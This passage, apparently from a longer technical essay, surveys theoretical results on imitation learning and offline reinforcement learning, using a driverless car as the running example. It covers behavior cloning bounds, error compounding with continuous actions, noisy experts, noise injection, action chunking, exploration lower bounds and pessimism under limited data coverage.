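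Knowing how the world responds also helps. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* introduces MIMIC-MD, an algorithm for a learner that has the exact transition probabilities, as a perfect simulator would supply. The algorithm copies the expert wherever the recordings show what to do. Elsewhere it picks actions that bring its distribution of states as close as possible to the expert's. The learner does no real driving. One form of the algorithm's bound is of order |S|H^(3/2)/n, which for this car improves on cloning's rate by a factor of about 24.

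### Four tasks

Foster and colleagues tested the horizon result on four tasks. In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot has to walk forward. BeamRider is an Atari shooting game. In Car, a car has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. In Dyck, a language model has to close a string of open brackets in the right order.

For each task, they used a trained network as the expert, recorded n of its runs, each of length H, and trained a fresh network of the same architecture on the recordings with the logarithmic loss. They then ran both networks and compared their rewards for different values of n and H. They rescaled the rewards so that longer runs did not automatically have more reward to lose.

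On Walker2d and BeamRider, the clone's shortfall shrank with more demonstrations and was largely independent of the horizon H. On Dyck, a longer string of brackets can require a more complicated policy, so the other term in the bound, log|Π|, may grow with H. A shortfall that grew with H there would therefore be compatible with the theorem.

These results support the theory in a setting that favors it, because giving the clone the expert's architecture makes the expert realizable more or less by design. The same is not true of a human driver. Walker2d is also an awkward test of the bound above. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) points out that the logarithmic-loss guarantee becomes empty for a deterministic expert with continuous actions, such as joint torques.

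### What interaction can add

The lower bound of order H/n is a worst-case bound, so interaction may still do better than recordings alone in other cases. Foster and colleagues construct three cases where it does.

Interaction can help with representation by letting the learner use a simpler class of policies than cloning needs. For instance, a driver might choose between two equally good lanes by a rule too complicated to copy. A learner that finds out how to drive in both lanes by interacting doesn't need that rule.

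Interaction can also help when the expert reports how good an action is, not just which action they would take. The learner can then tell serious mistakes from minor ones. Recordings of actions alone don't contain this information.

In the remaining case, the learner explores on purpose by going to a state that the expert avoids, because the expert's answer there reveals how they act everywhere else. One such query could replace many recordings. This benefit would be the hardest to obtain on a public road, since an unfinished policy would have to deliberately go where a good driver would not.

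*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin, Foster and colleagues, 2026) takes the representation case much further. Its learner has to represent only the expert's value function, the Q in the definition of μ. This function can be much simpler than the expert's policy, because two equally good lanes have the same value however the driver chooses between them.

Their algorithm, OVI, builds a policy one time step at a time. To learn step h, it runs the policy it has learned for the earlier steps and asks the expert for an action in the states it reaches. Among the value functions it can represent, it then looks for the one that gives the expert's actions the largest advantage over its own. It shifts probability toward actions with higher values under that function, and repeats. By the end, the expert has little advantage under any of these value functions.

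Viano and colleagues also prove that recordings cannot replace the queries here. They construct problems with only two decisions per run and two candidate value functions, in which any offline learner needs a number of demonstrations proportional to the number of states.

In their experiments on four small control tasks, the expert was a network with two hidden layers of 64 units, and the learners' layers ranged from 64 units down to 2. Offline methods got ten expert runs and interactive methods got ten rounds of labels, with 50 repetitions. Cloning and DAgger did well at full width but got worse as the network shrank, while OVI still performed well at the smallest width. DAgger queries the expert too, so interaction helped the small networks much more when they used it to learn values than when they used it to copy actions.

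The guarantee requires far too many expert queries to be practical. For runs scored between 0 and 1 and a tolerated gap of 0.1, the number of queries is of order H⁵ × 10⁴. With H = 600, that is about 8 × 10¹⁷ before constants and logarithms, which would take about 2.5 billion years to label at ten a second. The experiments used a simplified version of the algorithm.

### Paying by the label

The comparison so far has been by number of runs, so a recorded minute of driving counts the same as a minute in which the expert labels all 600 states the learner reached. Li and Zhang (2025), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count labeled states instead, which lets the learner query the expert on one state and skip the other 599.

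Their algorithm, Stagger, is a version of DAgger that does exactly this. The current policy drives, the computer picks one state at random from the run, the expert labels it, and the policy changes before the next run. For a deterministic, realizable expert, the gap after N labels is at most

μH (log|Π| + 2 log(1/δ)) / N.

With the same million policies, δ = 0.05 and μ = 10, Stagger needs about 119,000 labels to guarantee a gap of one step. Under the simple bound, cloning needs about 10,000 recordings, which contain 6 million labeled decisions. Answering a query is more work than driving normally, but Stagger has the better guarantee for the same total work as long as the ratio of work per label to work per recorded decision stays well below R/μ, which here is 60. If some mistake can't be repaired, so that μ = R, Stagger loses this advantage.

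Interaction saves the expert's time but requires the learner to drive. Each of the 119,000 labels comes from a separate run by an unfinished policy. Li and Zhang assume that such runs have no downside, and leave the downsides of interacting with the environment to later work. That assumption is reasonable for a simulated robot, but for a car in traffic it leaves out the harm that Premise 3 is about.

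In tests on four simulated robots, with runs of 1,000 steps, Stagger matched or beat cloning on several of them while using half as many labels. The gains were smaller on the easier tasks, Ant and Hopper. These robots have continuous actions, which the theory does not cover.

Developers usually have some recordings already, and Li and Zhang's second algorithm, Warm-Stagger, starts from those. It discards every policy that contradicts the recordings before it starts acting and asking for labels. On the same robots, with each interactive label counted as two recorded ones, Warm-Stagger with a suitable share of recordings needed the fewest labels overall.

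A constructed example shows how the recordings help. An expert drives along the edge of a cliff, where any wrong action is fatal, and occasionally slips onto a safe slope. A wrong action on the slope leads to a rest area, where a learner that hasn't learned the way out stays stuck for the rest of the run. The expert never visits the rest area, so cloning never learns how to leave it. Stagger could query the expert there, but its early policies keep going over the cliff before reaching it. Warm-Stagger learns the cliff edge from the recordings, so it reaches the rest area without going over the cliff and needs only a few queries to learn the way out.

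Li and Zhang simulated a version with 200 states along the edge, 1,000 on the slope and 100 decisions per run. When Warm-Stagger started with 800 recorded decisions, it did clearly better than either method alone for the same total number of labels. With only 200 recorded decisions, it still had to learn parts of the cliff edge by driving there.

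## Where recordings alone fail, and repairs that keep the expert in control

The guarantee for cloning with the logarithmic loss assumes that the learner can copy the expert exactly. In driving it can't, because steering angles are continuous, drivers make mistakes, a network may not be able to represent everything a person does, and the car's cameras miss things that a driver sees.

### Steering angles never match exactly

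The guarantee relies on keeping p small, where p is the chance that the clone and the expert disagree at least once in a run. Suppose the expert turns the wheel by 3.20 degrees and the clone by 3.21. That counts as a disagreement, and something like it happens in practically every run, so p is 1 and the bound does not rule out total failure. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that more data does not help. Even when the expert's action is a gently varying function of one number, n exact samples reduce the learner's average error to about 1/n, but its action still differs from the expert's with probability 1.

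A hundredth of a degree is harmless unless the difference grows. Simchowitz and colleagues therefore look at systems that are *stable*, meaning that the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially fast, both when nobody steers and when the expert does. This looks like the easiest possible setting. Yet they construct a family of stable systems in which a learner can bring its error on the expert's states down to a small size e, while its error when it acts for itself is at least of order

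min(1.05^H × e, a constant).

The growth factor is about 130 for H = 100 and about 5 × 10¹² for H = 600. So at H = 600 the error in practice reaches the constant, which depends on how steep and sharply curved the learner's policy may be. At 5% a step, an error of one millimeter grows to a meter in about 142 steps, or 14 seconds for the lane-keeping car.

The theorem covers every learner that has only recordings and produces a *simple* policy, however it uses the recordings. A simple policy depends only on the current state and varies smoothly with it, and any random noise it adds is the same in every state. The theorem holds even if the learner is told the reward, so it also covers offline reinforcement learning.

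The proof uses two systems that a learner cannot distinguish using the recordings. In a numerical version, the state has two parts, x and y, and the action has two parts, u and v.

System A: next x = 1.2x + 0.3y + u, next y = −0.3x + 0.6y + v

System B: next x = −0.95x + 0.3y + u, next y = 0.6y + v

With u = v = 0, both systems settle back to zero. In A, x would grow by 20% a step on its own, but it pushes y in the opposite direction, and y then pulls x back.

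The expert knows which system it is in. In A it plays u = −1.2x − 0.3y and v = 0.3x, and in B it plays u = 0.95x − 0.3y and v = 0. Both bring x to zero in one step. But in the recordings x starts at zero and stays there, so they show only the expert playing u = −0.3y while y shrinks by 40% a step, which looks the same in A and B.

A clone that has learned the response to y will apply u = ax − 0.3y, where a is a guess. The term −0.3y cancels the pull of y on x, which had kept A stable. Each step then multiplies x by 1.2 + a in A and by a − 0.95 in B. So x shrinks in A only if a is between −2.2 and −0.2, and in B only if a is between −0.05 and 1.95. These ranges don't overlap, and the best compromise, a = −0.125, lets x grow by 7.5% a step in either system.

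The construction also requires the clone to start with a small error in x. The full version creates this error by starting half of the runs in another region, where the expert's action follows a curve that n recordings determine only approximately. The clone therefore lands slightly to one side of x = 0, where the expert lands exactly.

If the learner could distinguish A from B, it could restrict itself to policies that keep the system it was in stable, and the problem would disappear.

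Simchowitz and colleagues simulated their construction and trained several kinds of policy on it. As plain cloning trained longer, its error on held-out recordings fell while its error in operation rose. Random actions did better than every trained policy, because disturbances die out in the system unless something keeps reacting to them. A diffusion policy, a generative network that can produce several distinct actions for one state, did better than plain cloning, and improved further when it carried out actions in blocks of four or eight.

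In systems where disturbances grow unless the expert corrects them, the error of any offline method can grow like 2^H until it reaches a constant, even if the policy has a memory or randomizes its actions. The proof requires a state with many dimensions, at least 57 for H = 600.

Neither theorem fits a car exactly. With the steering wheel held still, a small error in heading makes the car drift out of its lane at a steady rate, so the disturbance neither dies away nor doubles ten times a second. The theorems rule out a general guarantee that recordings alone are enough for continuous control, but they don't show how quickly a particular car's errors will grow.

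### An expert who slips

*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* returns to discrete actions, with an expert who can make mistakes. At each step, the recorded driver follows the intended policy with probability 1 − η and otherwise takes an action drawn from a noise distribution, and the car carries out whichever action is chosen. The goal is to match the intended policy without the mistakes. The main theorems make this easier by assuming the learner knows η and the noise distribution.

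For a deterministic expert, the guarantee for cloning then requires a number of demonstrations proportional to

(1 − η)^−(H+2).

With 5% noise, this factor is about 187 for H = 100 and 2.6 × 10¹³ for H = 600. The paper also proves that every offline method needs exponentially many demonstrations in the worst case. That lower bound contains an extra factor of η, so the growth it establishes is about 20 times smaller, but still very large at H = 600.

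The cause is a shortage of clean runs, meaning runs without a slip. At 5% noise, only about one in 23 trillion runs of 600 decisions is clean. In the worst case, a single slip takes the car somewhere that gives no information about what the driver would have done without the slip, so the last decisions can be learned only from clean runs.

If the learner drives and the same error-prone expert labels the states it reaches, a mistake by the expert corrupts one label but doesn't steer the car off course. The paper's online algorithm, NAIL (Noise-robust Aggregation for Imitation Learning), needs a number of rounds proportional to H²/(1 − η)². With 5% noise (η = 0.05), it needs only about 11% more rounds than with no noise.

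The experiments are on arithmetic and language tasks. In one, a small language model had to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing down each running total. The teacher's noise rate was 20%, and it wrote only random totals after its first mistake, so only about 3 in 1,000 recorded solutions were correct to the end. Cloning these recordings taught the model nothing. The usual online methods also taught it nothing, even after more than a million interactions with the teacher. Two practical variants of NAIL reached perfect accuracy. On school mathematics problems with a very noisy teacher, only one of the two variants learned anything.

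This noise is harsher than most slips at the wheel. A driver whose hand slips usually corrects the car a moment later, and a clone can learn from the recording of that correction.

### An expert the learner cannot copy

*Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* gives the example of a driverless car that can't read hand signals at an intersection. The car has no policy that matches a human driver there, so it will make some mistakes. It could wait too long, or pull out when a police officer is telling it to stop. Recordings of a driver who did neither don't show which mistake is worse. The paper argues that a learner in this position must interact with its environment to find out which of its mistakes are serious.

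The theorems give this argument only partial support. Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, summarize a 2025 result by Rohatgi and colleagues on how far the learner's whole runs differ from the expert's. Standard training with the logarithmic loss can leave the learner further from the expert than the closest policy in the class, by a factor proportional to H. Another method that also uses only recordings keeps that factor constant, but it needs too much computation to be practical. The recordings therefore contain more information than standard cloning uses. Still, if even the closest policy departs from the expert in most runs, staying within a constant factor of its distance from the expert guarantees very little.

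*Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* finds a similar gap between what can be learned from the data and what a computer can feasibly do. If the learner knows how the world responds, it can compare every pair of policies and pick one close to the best match without many demonstrations. A class of a million policies would require about 500 billion comparisons.

Interaction doesn't always remove the difficulty. The paper cites a theorem by Jia and colleagues about problems with up to 2^H candidate policies. To do well on these problems, a learner must query the expert or try out actions a number of times proportional to the number of candidates. This holds even if the expert reports how good any action is, which is more information than DAgger requires.

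To get a practical method, the paper assumes that the learner's policy class is flexible enough that, in the states the expert visits, some policy in the class improves on the current one nearly as much as the best possible actions would. The part of the gap caused by the learner's limitations then grows like H instead of H². The algorithm, GUITAR (Guiding Imitaters with Arbitrary Resets), practices from chosen starting states, which is possible in a simulator but not on a real road. The learner should be able to reach these states on its own. A humanoid robot, for example, may be able to finish a backflip from the halfway point but not be able to get to that point.

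Liu and colleagues prove that recordings can do as well as interaction, even when the learner can't copy the expert, if imitation is measured by *reverse KL divergence*. This is the average, over the learner's own runs, of the logarithm of how much likelier each run is under the learner than under the expert. A learner scores well if it sticks to things the expert would plausibly do, even if it leaves out some of what the expert does. If the expert reveals, after each action, the probabilities it would have given to all the actions in that state, learning from the expert's runs has the same optimal guarantee as learning from the learner's runs, up to constant factors.

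Interaction can be worse than recordings if the expert reveals only how likely it would have been to take the action the learner took. For example, a learner might try two exits from a roundabout and be told that the expert would have taken each with a probability of 1%. It still wouldn't know which exit the expert prefers, whereas a recording of the expert would show it.

The same paper shows how methods like DAgger can fail. Suppose a bad policy keeps driving into a narrow alley. A good policy would also do badly there, but it almost never enters the alley. If training starts with the bad policy, the pool fills up with states from the alley. The good policy looks worse on that pool, so the learner keeps the bad one. Liu and colleagues construct a case with two policies and two decisions in which this happens with a fixed probability, no matter how the learner selects from its past runs.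 Their remedy gives less weight to states that the policy being evaluated would rarely reach.

These guarantees suit language models better than human drivers, because a human can't report the probability of every steering angle. The bounds also require the expert to have some chance of producing any run the learner might produce, and they get weaker as that chance shrinks. A driver who never goes near the edge of the road fails this condition, as in the analysis of ALICE.

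### What the expert sees and the learner does not

A driver feels ice on the road through the steering wheel. A network with only cameras may not detect the ice at first, but it could infer it from how the car responds. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies hidden facts of this kind, which stay the same for a whole run and gradually show in what happens.

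To let a network infer such facts, engineers give it a history of recent states and actions. This often causes *latching*, where the network just repeats its last action, as with the car that keeps braking. Swamy and colleagues list reports of latching in steering, braking and acceleration.

They explain it with a toy problem that has five levers, one of which is right for the whole run. The expert knows which one. The learner doesn't, but after each pull it gets a signal, sometimes false, of whether the lever was right.

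Suppose the expert pulls the right lever 90% of the time and each of the others 2.5% of the time. In the recordings, a pull of lever 1 is then 36-to-1 evidence that lever 1 is right rather than, say, lever 2. The clone learned from histories in which the expert made every pull, so if its own first pull, a blind guess, is lever 1, it treats that pull as 36-to-1 evidence too. If the signals are false 10% of the time, a signal that the lever was wrong counts only 9 to 1 the other way. The clone still favors lever 1 by 4 to 1 over any other lever, and every further pull adds to its confidence. If the signals are false only 1% of the time, the signal counts 99 to 1, and the clone then favors each of the other levers over lever 1.

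A small change in the numbers can therefore determine whether cloning works. In one simulated setting, the clone was still repeating its first guess after 2,000 pulls and did no better than chance. A learner that treats its own pulls as guesses and counts only the signals matched the expert whenever the signals carried any information.

Two simulated robots showed a similar pattern. Each had to run at a target speed that the expert could see. One robot was told only whether it was too fast or too slow, and the other did not see the target until step 200. Giving the clone the last five steps of history made it perform worse, but the same history did not make DAgger worse.

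Swamy and colleagues prove that access to the environment is enough for learners to match the expert's average reward in the long run by training on their own runs, provided that the hidden fact eventually shows in the history and early mistakes are repairable. They also construct problems in which an offline learner's early mistakes keep its average reward low forever. But more driving won't help if the cameras never pick up a hand signal and nothing later reveals it.

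### Pushing the expert off course

One recording with x away from zero would have been enough to distinguish systems A and B. Simchowitz and colleagues use this idea to show that plain cloning avoids exponential growth in error under two conditions, even in a system that would be unstable without the expert. The expert's states must be spread smoothly over a whole region at every step after the start, and the expert must be able to bring the system back after a push.

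Careful drivers don't spread out like this on their own, but engineers can make them do so by adding random noise to the expert's actions before the vehicle carries them out. The noise pushes the car off its line, and the expert steers it back. The recording pairs each state with the action the expert intended, without the noise. The noise therefore changes where the car goes but not the recorded actions, whereas the slips in the noisy-expert theorem change both.

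DART, which Laskey and colleagues introduced in 2017, fits the noise to the learner's mistakes. Wang and Kantor (2026), in *Policy-Calibrated DAgger*, describe how it works:

1. The expert drives with some noise in the controls, and the computer records the states and the intended actions.
2. The learner trains on these recordings, and the computer measures how its actions differ from the expert's in the same states.
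3. The next noise has the same pattern as those differences, so a learner that errs mostly in steering leads to noise mostly in the steering. Its overall size is set to the error that the developers expect of the finished policy.
4. The expert drives again with the new noise, and the process repeats.

The learner never drives, but the expert has to fight the controls for hours, and the developers have to start again if they guess the final error wrongly.

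Fitting the noise may be unnecessary. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* proves that noise of a fixed size, equally strong in every direction, is enough to prevent error from growing exponentially if the expert can recover from pushes. The noise enters through the controls, as the learner's mistakes will, so it tends to push the system toward the states those mistakes would lead to. On a simulated running robot, fixed noise did about as well as methods that collect data in rounds. On a simulated humanoid, it was more reliable than both DAgger, whose early policies produced poor runs, and DART, which sometimes shaped its noise too aggressively.

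For a car, this is a much milder trial than letting an unfinished policy drive, because a competent human corrects every deviation. A twitching steering wheel is still a hazard in traffic, and noise gentle enough for a public road will produce recoveries only from small deviations.

### Editing the recordings

Developers can also record a normal drive and alter the data afterwards, as Pomerleau and the NVIDIA team did with their shifted images. In *ChauffeurNet* (2018), Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale applied this idea to whole paths. They moved a point near the middle of a recorded path and fitted a smooth curve through it, so that the car appeared to drift away and then return. Some of the altered paths run into other cars or off the road, so training penalizes these events instead of imitating everything in the data.

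Editing recordings produces crashes without hurting anybody. But the other cars in an edited recording still move as they did originally, when nobody had swerved toward them. The method can therefore teach a network what path to take to get back on course, but not how other people would react.

Policy-Calibrated DAgger also edits recordings, though it still lets the learner act. It starts from a version of DAgger in which the expert watches and takes over when the robot gets into trouble. Wang and Kantor estimate how far the policy tends to stray from the recorded corrections. They scatter artificial starting points at about that distance and compute a smooth path from each back to the expert's path. The policy trains on both the real and the artificial corrections.

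They tested this on simulated robot arms in cluttered spaces, with a planning program as the expert. On a flat three-joint arm, cloning from 500 demonstrations succeeded 68% of the time. Five rounds of takeovers raised this to 87.3%, and adding the artificial corrections raised it to 89.3%, with an average gain over takeovers alone of 2.8 points across the rounds. On a more realistic arm reaching for a lever in an engine room, takeovers alone barely improved on cloning's 58%, because most collisions happened within the first second. With artificial corrections, the arm succeeded 68.8% of the time after one round and 63.4% after two, but with standard errors of four to five points.

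The best amount of noise shrank as the policy improved. In the first round it was 8 to 16 times the arm's typical movement per step, and by the fourth round it was only 2 to 4 times. Developers who set the noise only at the start will probably use too much later. The method gets more out of each takeover, so it may reduce the number of trials, but it doesn't keep the expert in control throughout.

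### Acting in blocks

In systems A and B, errors die out if left alone, but the clone makes them grow by reacting wrongly at every step. *Action chunking* gives errors time to shrink by having the policy observe the state, choose a series of actions, and carry them all out before observing again. If an error shrinks by a tenth per step on its own, it falls to 43% of its original size during a chunk of 8 actions and to about 10% during a chunk of 22.

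*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* proves that sufficiently long action chunks keep error from growing exponentially in systems that are stable without feedback. Chunking requires no new data or trials. Many robot arms meet the stability condition because a low-level controller steers the arm to whatever position the policy commands. A car might come close if its network planned a path and a conventional controller kept the car on it. But chunking can't help in a system unstable without feedback, so the expert's data have to change.

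Chunks also make a car slower to react. At 30 meters a second, a car that commits to one second of actions travels 30 meters before its policy can respond to a child stepping off the curb.

### What remains of Premise 1

Premise 1 is false as a claim about every learner that imitates an expert. Cloning has a guarantee when the actions are discrete and the learner's policy class contains the expert's policy. With continuous actions, adding noise to the expert's controls can supply the missing examples of recovery from errors while the expert stays in control, so even then the data need not come from the learner's own policy.

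Recordings of an expert's normal driving cannot support a general guarantee when actions are continuous, when the expert often makes mistakes, or when the expert acts on information that the learner lacks. If no policy available to the learner matches the expert, the recordings may still contain enough information for some guarantees, but nobody has a practical, general way to extract it.

The best reason for letting the learner act is that the expert may have information the learner lacks. A driver who can feel the ice never behaves like someone who is unsure whether there is any, so recordings of that driver don't show how to drive with that uncertainty, even if the steering wheel is shaken during recording. The learner has to find out what happens when it acts while unsure, which takes runs of its own on a real road or in a sufficiently accurate simulator.

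## Why reinforcement learning has to try unknown actions

Premise 1 also covers the search for the best possible policy, which may include actions the expert never takes. Somebody has to take such an action to find out whether it is better than the usual one.

### Two worlds with the same recordings

Suppose a route has a main road and a side road that runs through an underpass, and every recorded driver takes the main road. A trip scores between 0 and 600 for progress toward the destination, and the main road always scores 500. The side road scores 600 in World A, where the underpass is clear, and 0 in World B, where the underpass is too low for the car. The two worlds are otherwise identical.

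No recording shows the underpass, so any set of recordings is equally likely in both worlds. Whatever the learner computes from them, it takes the side road with the same probability q in World A as in World B. It therefore loses 100(1 − q) points in A and 500q in B. The best compromise is q = 1/6, which loses about 83 points in either world. In general, if the untried action could gain g points or cost c, a learner that may not try it loses at least

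gc/(g + c)

in one of the two worlds.

Even a billion more trips along the main road would not show the agent which world it is in. A single trip down the side road would, but in World B the agent would lose 500 points and might do damage that no later run can undo.

A clone of these drivers has an imitation gap of zero in both worlds, even though it misses 100 points in World A.

The proof requires both worlds to be possible. With a height sign or a good map, the learner could tell them apart without a trial, and engineers can rule out many possible worlds this way. It also doesn't matter who makes the trip. If one recorded driver had gone through the underpass, the learner could have used that recording.

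### The combination lock

Testing one unknown action may take a single trial, but finding a rewarded sequence of them can take far more. A lock with ten binary choices has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences. If only one earns a reward and the learner gets no signal before the end, it has to try them one after another, which takes about 512 runs on average. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (2022) uses a lock of this kind, where every step looks the same until the last, to prove that the number of runs any learner needs can grow exponentially with the length of the sequence.

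*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes a lock that is easier to open. The learner can see how far it has got, and a wrong choice ends the run at once. A careful learner repeats the choices it knows are right, then tests the next one. Each failed run reveals one more correct choice, so the learner opens the lock within 11 runs.

A learner that explores at random learns much less from the same lock. A common method usually takes the action that has earned the most reward so far and occasionally takes a random one. *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that this amounts to tossing a coin at every step until the first reward arrives. If the lock requires ten choices, the learner has about a 37% chance of not having opened it after 1,024 runs.

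Driving is usually easier to learn by reinforcement than either lock, because the lane reward arrives ten times a second and most wrong choices don't end the run. Imitation also makes the lock easy, because a clone can learn to open it from one recording of somebody who knows the combination.

### A lower bound on the number of runs

Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, prove a lower bound for learners that may explore however they like. The learner runs as many episodes as it wants, then stops and names a policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, this policy must come within α points of the best possible total reward. In the worst case, the expected number of episodes is at least

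H³SA log(1/δ) / (3456 α²),

where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and each reward lies between 0 and 1. (The paper writes ε for α.)

The proof extends the two-worlds argument to a large family of nearly identical worlds. The learner chooses how long to wait at the start, then a path through a branching tree, then a final action. The final action leads to a good state or a bad one, each with probability ½, except that in every world but one, a single combination of waiting time, path and action makes the good state slightly more likely. There are about HSA combinations, and the learner must try each about (H/α)² times to detect such a small advantage. Multiplying these two numbers gives the bound.

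For H = 600, 1,026 states, two actions, α = 6 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 10.7 million one-minute runs, or 20 years of nonstop driving. In the proof's reference world, half of those runs end in the bad state whatever the learner does.

The bound assumes that the rules of the world can change from one step to the next. If they stay the same, H³ becomes H², which would reduce the 20 years to about 12 days if the constant is similar. But a car with cameras has far more than 1,026 possible states, so a practical learner must generalize from states it has seen to similar ones.

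### What the log has to contain

An offline learner leaves the trying to others. Whether their log is enough depends on coverage, which theorists measure with a number called *concentrability*. For runs of fixed length, let d^π(s, a) be the share of its decisions in which a policy π is in state s and takes action a. Let d^D(s, a) be the share of such decisions in the log. Then

C_π = the maximum over all s and a of d^π(s, a) / d^D(s, a).

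Zero divided by zero counts as zero, and any positive number divided by zero counts as infinity. If a policy makes 2% of its decisions in the underpass and 0.1% of the logged decisions were made there, C_π is at least 20. If no logged decisions were made there, C_π is infinite.

This definition is based on single decisions, so the log doesn't need to contain a whole run like those π would produce. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give the example of a world with one state and two actions, where each logged action was chosen by coin toss. Only one logged run in 1,024 would follow a given ten-step plan. But each action makes up half the log, so C_π is at most 2, and a log of moderate size is enough to evaluate any plan.

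Older guarantees required the log to cover every policy the learner might consider. This is impractical in a world where each sequence of actions leads to its own branch. Ten binary choices create 1,024 branches, so at least one policy has a C_π of 1,024 or more however the developers collect the log. To cover every policy, somebody must already have explored every branch.

### Pessimism

Without such coverage, a learner that picks the action with the highest estimated value tends to pick one that scored well by luck in a few tries. Suppose the log has 1,000 trips on one route, with an average score of 500 and a margin of error of 10. It has two trips on another, with an average of 560 and a margin of 300. A learner that uses *pessimism* compares the lower limits, 490 and 260, and chooses the first route.

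The guarantee takes one line to prove. Let R(a) be the true average score of route a and L(a) its lower limit, and assume that no lower limit is above the true average. If â is the route with the highest lower limit and a* is the best route, then R(â) ≥ L(â) ≥ L(a*), and so

R(a*) − R(â) ≤ R(a*) − L(a*).

The loss is at most the uncertainty about the best route, however little data the log contains on the others. The same argument works with any other route in place of a*, so if the best route is missing from the log, the learner still does nearly as well as the best of the well-documented routes.

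For whole policies, Jiang and Xie describe a method that keeps every candidate value function consistent with the log. It scores each policy by the lowest value that any of these functions gives it, and chooses the policy with the highest score. With high probability, its shortfall against any policy π in its class is at most of order

H² √(C_π log(|F||Π|/δ) / N),

where N is the number of logged decisions, F is the set of candidate value functions, and H is the effective horizon. A policy with four times the C_π needs four times as much data for the same guarantee.

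The learner can therefore do about as well as the best policy that the log covers well. In the underpass example, it stays on the main road, which is the right choice in World B but misses 100 points in World A.

Exploring learners often add a bonus to actions they are unsure about. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, turn that bonus into a penalty. They describe the resulting policy as a "best effort" given the log, and their analysis doesn't assume that the log has sufficient coverage.

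Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, connect this theory with cloning through C*, which measures how well the log covers the best policy. C* = 1 means the log comes from the best policy itself. When C* is very close to 1, the error of their pessimistic method falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of samples in the log. For more mixed logs, the error falls in proportion to 1/√N, so a hundred times the data makes it only ten times smaller.

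Pessimism isn't always the best way to use a log. In a problem with a single state, if the best action makes up more than half the log, a learner can ignore the rewards and copy the most common action. Its error then falls exponentially with N. Pessimism can't match that rate without knowing beforehand that the best action is this common in the log.

### When coverage is not enough

The pessimistic guarantee also requires F to contain the true value function of every policy in the class. For the policy that the learner competes with, F must also be *Bellman complete*, which means that if we use any function in F to estimate the value from the next step on, and calculate the current action's value from that estimate, the result is also in F. Adding functions to F can break this condition, so a larger network won't necessarily satisfy it.

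Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, show how badly things can go without it. They describe each state and action by d numbers, called features, and assume that the value of every policy is a weighted sum of them. Their log covers all the features as evenly as possible. For a single decision, ordinary regression would find the weights from a modest amount of data. For H decisions, any method needs on the order of

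(d/2)^H

samples in the worst case just to estimate roughly how good a given policy is. With ten features and ten decisions, that is nearly 10 million. With 600 decisions, it is a number with 420 digits.

This happens because the learner estimates what an action is worth from its estimate of the next step, which depends on the step after that, and in this construction each step back enlarges the error by a constant factor. The same difficulty applies to finding a good policy, because a learner that can either accept a fixed reward or enter the difficult world has to know what that world is worth. The world is small, with on the order of dH states and only two actions, so a learner that could act there could explore it directly.

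Covering the features is a weaker condition than covering the states and actions. But Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) prove in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* that even the stronger condition isn't enough. In their example, the logged data cover every policy, with concentrability of at most 16, and every policy's true value function is one of only two candidates. Any learner still needs at least on the order of S^(1/3) samples, where S is the number of states and can be as large as we like.

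The trouble in this case is that the log includes states that no policy can reach, and these create false correlations with the states that matter. If the log can contain only states that some policy reaches, the proof gives a slightly weaker result. The learner then needs a number of samples that grows either as a power of S or exponentially in the concentrability or the effective horizon.

That left open whether a log that covers only the best policy would be enough if the learner also had completeness. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) shows that it is not enough for a learner that models only the best policy's value function. The paper's example resembles a junction where two turns are almost equally good for a driver who knows both roads. The log shows the right action on one road, but on the other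 the right action is one of two that nobody has tried. The learner can know almost exactly what each turn is worth to the best policy and still not know which road it could drive safely. Working that out from the log can take on the order of √S samples.

Liu, Snyder and Wei also identify conditions under which logs are enough. One combination is completeness and a clear gap in value between the best and second-best actions. For learners of this kind, they give the first guarantee for Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a widely used pessimistic method, that covers problems with too many states to list in a table.

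Imitation from recordings can also succeed with enough coverage. Viano and colleagues' lower bound for offline learners does not apply if the expert visits all the states that the learner's candidate policies would reach, and visits them often enough.

### When a log beats cloning

If the log contains only an expert's driving, a developer could clone it. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) prove in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* that offline reinforcement learning has no general advantage over cloning in this case. When the expert is optimal and the total reward is at most 1, every offline method has a worst-case error of at least order |S|H/N, and cloning achieves that up to logarithmic factors.

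Rewards are more useful when the task has only a few *critical states*, where the learner must choose precisely. In a wide hall, a robot can head in many directions and still reach the door. A reinforcement learner can learn from the rewards that all of these directions are good enough, while a clone is trained to copy whichever one the expert took. At the narrow doorway, both methods have to get the action right. In a cliff world, rewards lose this advantage because every state is critical.

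Noisy logs help for a different reason: they record what happens after a mistake. Under a coverage condition, Kumar and colleagues' bound for offline reinforcement learning on noisy data grows as √H, while the bound for cloning on the same amount of expert data grows as H.

In their robot experiments, cloning from expert data succeeded 14.5% of the time on a simulated task in which an arm moves an object, opens a drawer and grasps what is inside. CQL succeeded 85.7% of the time using an equal amount of noisy data that included failed attempts. Most of this gain came from the data, since CQL trained on the expert data reached only 23.5% with careful tuning and 12.3%, slightly worse than cloning, without it. Cloning also did better on a door-opening task with data recorded from a human, at 86.3% against 79.1% for CQL.

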